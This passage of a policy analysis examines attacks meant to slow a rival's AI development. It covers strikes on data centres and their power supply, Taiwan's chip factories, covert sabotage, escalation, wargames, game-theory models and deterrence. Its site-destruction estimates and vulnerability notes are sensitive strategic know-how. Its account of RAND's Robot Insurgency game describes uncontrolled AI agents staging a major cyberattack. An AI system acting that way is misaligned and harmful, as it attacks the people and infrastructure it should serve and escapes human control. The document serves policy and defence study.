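If the developer gives research priority, it can lose half its sites before research slows, apart from perhaps a few weeks spent restarting. It would lose customers and revenue, but a developer that believed superintelligence was near, or a government that had taken control of the developer, would probably accept that. To erase an American lead of about seven months, an attacker would have to destroy more than six of the ten sites.

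An attacker would also have to cripple every leading American developer. If it crippled only OpenAI, then Anthropic and Google would carry on, and the government could lend OpenAI some of their chips. Satellite images do not show which buildings house the important research, so an attacker might waste many of its strikes on sites that run models for customers.

The table leaves out new construction, which would shorten the delays. A developer that added ten sites over the next year could make up for three lost sites in 3.6 months without rebuilding them. The delays could be longer if experienced staff died in the attack or insurers refused to cover the remaining sites. Repeated strikes would be worse. An analyst at T-Investments said Yandex could shift work among its five data centres only if the attacks stopped.

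### What protection costs

Fences and cameras at data centres are meant to stop intruders on foot, not drones. Since March, companies and governments have been considering stronger defences. The prices in this table are rough and come from outside the AI industry.

| Defence | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and jamming equipment | Up to a few million dollars a site | Little use against missiles |
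| Spare transformers and chillers | A few million dollars for each large transformer | Shortens an outage but doesn't prevent one |
| A Patriot missile battery | About $1.1 billion, including missiles | Each missile costs about $4 million, far more than a drone |
| Burial | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars in total | Slow to build, and hard to cool or upgrade |

Spare equipment is probably the best value because it helps no matter what caused the damage. Nets and jammers are cheap enough to be worth having wherever drones are a serious threat.

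Air defence makes more sense for a giant campus than for an ordinary cloud site. A Patriot battery would add less than 4% to the cost of Stargate UAE. If the Emirates instead built ten 100-megawatt sites, too far apart to share a battery, giving each its own would add about 37%. Dispersal reduces the damage from any one strike but makes the sites more expensive to defend. A sensible plan would probably disperse the sites, give most of them cheap protection and save the missiles for whatever is hardest to replace.

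The Emirates are considering most of these measures, including air defences, blast-resistant concrete and putting the most sensitive computers inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the project's cost. Ukraine is already moving digital infrastructure underground, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. In August President Putin gave the Russian state the power to take over important infrastructure that it considers badly protected against drones, so a company that does not pay for its own defence may lose control of its facilities.

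The largest American clusters are far from any hostile air force, but distance protects them less than it used to. Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries, and someone could attack a data centre in Texas the same way. Attacking dozens of sites on the same day, before the owners and police knew what to look for, would be much harder.

### Attackers without an army

Groups and individuals have also tried to attack data centres, or the power lines and substations they depend on. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia and hoped to destroy about 70% of the internet. He had tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee, and received a ten-year prison sentence. Even with real explosives, he could not have destroyed that much of the internet, because far less than 70% of it depends on one building.

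Attacks on the power supply have gone further. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a blackout in Silicon Valley by rerouting electricity, but repairs took 27 days, and the police never caught the gunmen. In January 2026 arsonists cut the power to about 45,000 homes in Berlin, some of them for several days. The far-left group that claimed responsibility listed AI's energy use among its complaints.

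Better-armed groups can do more damage. The Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, have greatly increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft and Amazon are expanding. Houthi drones and missiles can reach most of the country, so the group could probably do to a Saudi data centre what Iran did to Amazon's.

Such attackers could disrupt a single site and scare investors, and they might force companies to spend more on security. Delaying a project by many months would require hitting most of a leading developer's sites in a short time, which they are very unlikely to do. The greater concern is that a state could avoid blame by making its own sabotage look like the work of local extremists.

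### Taiwan's factories

Attacks on chip factories would leave existing clusters running, but developers might have to wait years for new chips.

Taiwan is usually estimated to make about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, though its share is falling as TSMC expands abroad. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. But the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged with their memory, so the American factory could not yet fully replace Taiwan's.

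Even a small accident can disrupt a chip factory for months. In 2021, a fire damaged 23 machines at a Renesas chip plant in Japan, and restoring full production took about three months. The extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits would be the hardest to replace, because ASML delivers only about 50 a year. If a war destroyed 150, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for three years.

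China could also blockade Taiwan, which might stop chip production within weeks or months by cutting off the island's fuel. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half its electricity, and the island stores only about eleven days' worth. The government could keep TSMC running for longer by rationing power to households and other industries. Stopping ships would not prevent exports of finished chips, which are light and usually leave by air.

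Losing Taiwan's chip factories would hurt the United States more than China, because American developers buy far more of their chips. In a hypothetical example, the United States starts with 7 units of compute and adds 7 a year, while China starts with 1 and adds 1. If the factories stop production, the United States can add only 1 a year and China 0.5.

| After two years | United States | China | Ratio |
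|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan keeps producing | 21 | 3 | 7 to 1 |
| Taiwan stops | 9 | 2 | 4.5 to 1 |

China would be closer to the United States in relative terms, but it would have less compute than if it had left Taiwan alone, and the United States would still have far more than China. The war would also severely damage China's trade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output.

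### Does AI make an invasion more likely?

Fear of American AI could give China an extra reason to attack Taiwan, but that reason is weakest when the threat seems most imminent. If Chinese leaders thought American developers were a year from superintelligence, destroying Taiwan's chip factories would come too late, as would a ban on new chips. An attack would slow development more if superintelligence were five or ten years away, but leaders who expected that much time could build up China's own chip industry instead of going to war.

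AI might also make an invasion harder. Swarms of cheap drones could threaten ships crossing the Taiwan Strait, though China could use drones as well. The more the American economy depends on Taiwanese chips, the more likely the United States is to defend the island. This protection may fade as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, but China would also gain less from wrecking Taiwan's factories if the United States could make the same chips at home.

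China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and political reasons will probably matter more than AI in any decision to invade. AI seems most likely to change the decision if China's leaders are already close to attacking and see the damage to American technology as an added benefit.

Capturing Taiwan's chip factories is a poor reason to invade, because China probably could not run them. The factories depend on machines and spare parts from ASML, chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. Many engineers might also flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that this dependence on foreign suppliers would leave its factories unable to operate after an invasion. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in 2021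 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own factories if China invaded.

China would still gain something by capturing TSMC's factories, because its engineers could take the machines apart and some of TSMC's staff would stay. But China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has employed senior former TSMC engineers for years, and it remains well behind because it has never been able to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine, which had not yet made a working chip. Captured machines might speed up that work, but the benefit would take years to arrive, while the loss of Taiwan's output would begin at once.

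## Would an attack stay limited?

An invasion of Taiwan would start a major war. A state that only wanted to slow a rival's AI would look for a smaller attack and hope the rival's response stayed small too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a state to begin with covert sabotage and to try harsher measures only if that failed.

### Too small to matter or too large to hide

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that the attacks a state can most easily hide or deny may also achieve the least. If a developer loses two weeks of training to sabotage, its engineers may well blame faulty chips, but nobody would accept that explanation for a six-month stoppage on several campuses.

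An attacker could try to build a long delay from several short ones. Suppose each act of sabotage delays the victim by a month and carries a 20% chance of discovery. A six-month delay takes six such acts, and the chance that the victim discovers at least one of them is about 74%. After the first discovery, the engineers would also recheck earlier failures they had blamed on bugs. Barnett and Scher's open questions about a world that relies on sabotage include whether repeated sabotage is viable and whether slow-moving governments would develop the methods in time.

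Better defences could leave rival states without mild options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Cyberattacks have rarely led to open fighting, which is fairly reassuring. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that this is partly because the attacks' effects tend to be limited and temporary. But an attack that erased a seven-month lead in AI would do far more damage than most past cyberattacks.

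According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government usually works out who was behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove it to the public. A saboteur should therefore expect American leaders to find out, and can only hope they decide not to act.

### When both sides keep the secret

Governments sometimes ignore an attack they know about. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that a state that hides its role shows its rival that it wants to keep the conflict limited, and the rival can cooperate by not exposing it. From late 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington kept quiet because officials feared that an angry public would demand a wider war. Carson finds similar behaviour in the Spanish Civil War,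 Vietnam and Afghanistan.

This suggests an answer to one difficulty with MAIM, which is that sabotage must be secret to be safe but known to deter. If the victim's government knew about the sabotage but its voters did not, it would get the warning without facing public pressure to retaliate.

Iran may have responded to Stuxnet, a deniable attack, with deniable attacks of its own. In 2012 an attack wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and others disrupted the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran, and many analysts thought it was retaliating for Stuxnet. Even if it was, neither side treated the exchange as a reason for war.

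Carson's cases differ from AI sabotage in where they took place. The Soviet pilots threatened American aircrews in Korea, whereas sabotage of a training cluster would probably hit the rival's own territory. The stakes of AI sabotage might also be higher, because a government can tolerate a secret setback in a distant war more easily than one it thinks will decide whether it remains a great power.

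Two governments can also keep an attack secret only if nobody else reveals it. A small security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. In 2023, American regulators adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they had judged it important to investors, unless the attorney general asked for a delay. A government therefore seems more likely to quietly tolerate a spoiled training run, which customers never see, than an attack that shuts down a data centre's cooling.

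### The record of covert operations

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. Only 25 (39%) brought a government that the United States supported to power. Many became public, though the count probably exaggerates how often secrecy fails because it cannot include operations that nobody discovered.

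The success rate is a poor guide to how often sabotage of AI would work. Overthrowing a government usually requires help from soldiers or politicians in the target country, while a hacker who wants to spoil a training run needs only access to the right computers. But O'Rourke's explanation of why leaders kept trying is relevant. They accepted poor odds because covert action was much cheaper than an invasion, and sabotaging a rival's AI would tempt leaders for the same reason.

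A failed covert operation can also make the next crisis worse. In April 1961 Cuban forces defeated an invasion by CIA-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs in about three days. The American planners had wanted to hide their country's role to avoid a confrontation with Moscow. The following year the Soviet Union sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to prevent another invasion.

### Trading a rook for a queen

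The obvious response to sabotage is to sabotage the attacker's AI in return. Mueller doubts that this threat would deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly lose its own AI if the leader lost a more valuable one.

Suppose that the leader has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first. If the two sides wreck each other's projects and start again as equals, the other state's chance rises from 10% to 50%, so the attacker gains even though the leader retaliated. This assumes that both rebuild at the same speed, but China would have much more trouble than the United States replacing its chips. Retaliation in kind might therefore hurt China more than the chess comparison implies, but it would still be a weak threat against a government that expected to lose anyway.

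To deter such a government, the victim would have to threaten something it values more than its AI, such as its armed forces, its trade or its hold on power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. The prize must be worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *I* is what the attacker loses by striking even without retaliation, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy first. For sabotage, *π* can stand for the chance that the victim doesn't retaliate. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, an attacker that is 99% sure of escaping retaliation needs a prize worth about 20. If it is only 90% sure, it needs one worth about 122, so even a modest chance of a terrible response is a strong deterrent.

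The paper argues that this kind of deterrence fails in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser too completely to fear retaliation. But a state that attacks an unfinished project still faces the victim's nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the loser's weapons would remain a threat even after the race ended.

Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI. Below some level of damage, however, a threat of nuclear retaliation would not be believable, and even the defender may not know in advance where that level is.

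Economic threats are more believable but also costly to carry out. In 2025 China's limits on exports of rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need, helped push Washington into a trade truce. Mueller notes that a threat to retaliate is most believable when retaliating would be in the victim's interest. After an act of sabotage, the United States would probably want to cut the attacker off from its chips and models anyway. The prospect of losing access might deter a state that still depended on them, but not one the United States had already cut off.

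An extreme way to make a threat believable is to automate it, as with the imaginary "doomsday machine" that Mueller mentions. If the machine misidentified the country responsible, it could start a war that no one had chosen.

### What players did in RAND's exercises

Because no government has yet faced this choice over AI, the main evidence about how officials might respond comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says RAND has run hundreds of simulations. Four of the scenarios, which account for 23 runs, bear on this question. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing an invented crisis, often playing the senior officials who advise the American president. Halfway through, they learn how the crisis has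 developed.

Cyber Surprise, the scenario closest to AI sabotage, had six sessions in 2025. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the scenario, in which a new Chinese AI system repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies begin to lose their access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan and American banks and factories. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Some raised the idea of acquiring the model through an intelligence operation. Several said they had to use their access or lose it, which is how the commitment problem might look to officials in a crisis.

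In Robot Insurgency, four groups faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in game time, they learnt that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had already retaliated against China would have hit the wrong target.

Players' beliefs about AI also affected how much risk they would accept. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has achieved AGI. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

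RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China stirs up unrest and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They struggled to determine who was responsible, and found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. State and local officials might also have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

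Exercises like these can show which options would tempt officials and what information they would lack. They are much less useful for judging whether an attack would stay limited, because the players advise only the American side. China's actions are scripted, so no player has to decide, as a Chinese leader, whether to retaliate. The crisis is also scripted, so a Chinese attack in the game is not evidence that China would attack.

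RAND's Breakwater game is aimed more directly at this question. It examines when competitors might use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of the game, so it is too soon to draw firm conclusions.

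Firmer conclusions would require many more runs under controlled conditions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, call for wargames designed as experiments, with a hypothesis to test and enough repetitions for statistical analysis. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute. AI players make wargames easier to repeat, but League and Dawson say nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in these games.

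### What the models assume

Mathematical models avoid some of these problems because anyone can see the rules and change the numbers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them reaches AGI.

The following numbers are invented to show how such a race works. The first country to AGI gets 10 and the other gets 4. A country that speeds up alone has an 80% chance of winning, and otherwise each has a 50% chance. If the winner sped up, both countries lose 1 because its AGI is riskier.

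| | Country B keeps a normal pace | Country B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country A keeps a normal pace | 7 each | A gets 4.4, B gets 8 |
| Country A speeds up | A gets 8, B gets 4.4 | 6 each |

Each country does better by speeding up no matter what the other does, so both end up with 6 when they could have had 7 by keeping a normal pace. If the penalty for the extra risk is 4 instead of 1, a country that speeds up alone gets 5.6, so it does better to keep a normal pace as long as the other does. This matches the study's main finding that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks look large compared with the benefit of being first.

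Neither country can attack the other in this model. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the loser gains something, because it can adopt AGI after its rival builds it. A state that expected to benefit from second place would have little reason to sabotage the winner, but the argument for MAIM depends on the assumption that coming second could be a catastrophe.

Root's June 2026 model does include sabotage, and the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though their economies would grow most if they cooperated. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because rivals that will meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. This result is a reason to doubt that the long relationship between the United States and China would by itself restrain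 them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops the assumption that the countries are identical. In its model, the leading country may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Root's model also allows for cooperation once he adds dangers that threaten both countries, so the result depends heavily on which dangers a model includes. Models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not how much either government fears losing the race.

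### What governments have said they would do

The United States has not made clear how it would respond to an attack on its AI industry. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", but Gekker and colleagues found no clear commitments to protect privately owned AI systems or punish an attack on them. They warn that adversaries may conclude that the risk of attacking is acceptable.

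China's general defence policy is to counterattack if attacked and never to use nuclear weapons first. If China followed this policy literally, it would respond to an American air strike on Horinger with conventional weapons. But American planners could not be sure that China would keep its no-first-use promise if its leaders thought the country's survival was at stake.

Both governments have also accepted a 2015 United Nations norm against using cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The norm is voluntary, and a training cluster may not count as critical infrastructure.

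In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues proposed a national AI deterrence strategy. The experts they consulted rated it the most important of all their priorities, though one heading in the paper ranks it tenth. A detailed and largely classified document would guide the government's response to different hostile acts, such as stealing weights, sabotage and coercing staff. A shorter public statement would warn adversaries. The paper mentions economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as possible responses. These might discourage theft, but a government that feared for its survival would probably accept them.

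The public statement would be hard to write. Mueller notes that a precise red line makes a threat more believable but lets an adversary safely go right up to it. If a leader announces a specific punishment and then fails to carry it out, the next threat is less believable. Gekker and colleagues add that naming AI sites as strategic assets could advertise their value and vulnerability. They also point out that no government office is currently responsible for developing such a policy.

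The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September could at least let either ask the other about an attack before retaliating.

### Private owners and foreign users

A company's employees would probably be the first to notice sabotage. The government would need the company's records to establish who was responsible, and the company might not want to share them. The company might also play down an attack to reassure customers, or blame a foreign state to excuse its own poor security. Mueller raises the possibility of AI companies attacking their commercial rivals, in which case no foreign state would be to blame.

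The site's location also matters. In 1987 a mine damaged the *Texaco Caribbean*, an American-owned tanker sailing under the Panamanian flag. The International Court of Justice later held that an attack on this ship was not in itself an attack on the United States. By similar reasoning, a strike on an Amazon data centre in the Emirates would be an attack on the Emirates, and the United States might need a request from the Emirates before it could claim to be defending them. Iran's strikes in the Gulf were not a peacetime test of this, because the United States was already at war with Iran.

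The same court case shows how hard it can be to justify retaliation afterwards. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 after a missile hit another tanker. In 2003 the court found that the evidence was not enough to show that Iran had fired the missile.

An attack on a data centre that serves customers around the world could harm people in many countries. If an attack on a site in Virginia cut off a German hospital from its records, Germany would have its own grievance against the attacker. This could strengthen deterrence, because the attacker would risk angering many countries. But each government would want to see the evidence and might prefer a different response. RAND's Societal Warfare report recommends that allies work together to establish who is responsible for an attack, and finds that they lack the arrangements to do so.

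Foreign users also complicate retaliation. Apple, for example, stores its Chinese customers' iCloud data in China with a local partner. If the United States attacked Chinese data centres in return for an attack on its own, it could easily damage an American company's business. Clusters used only for training have fewer outside users, but an attacker may not be able to identify them from satellite images.
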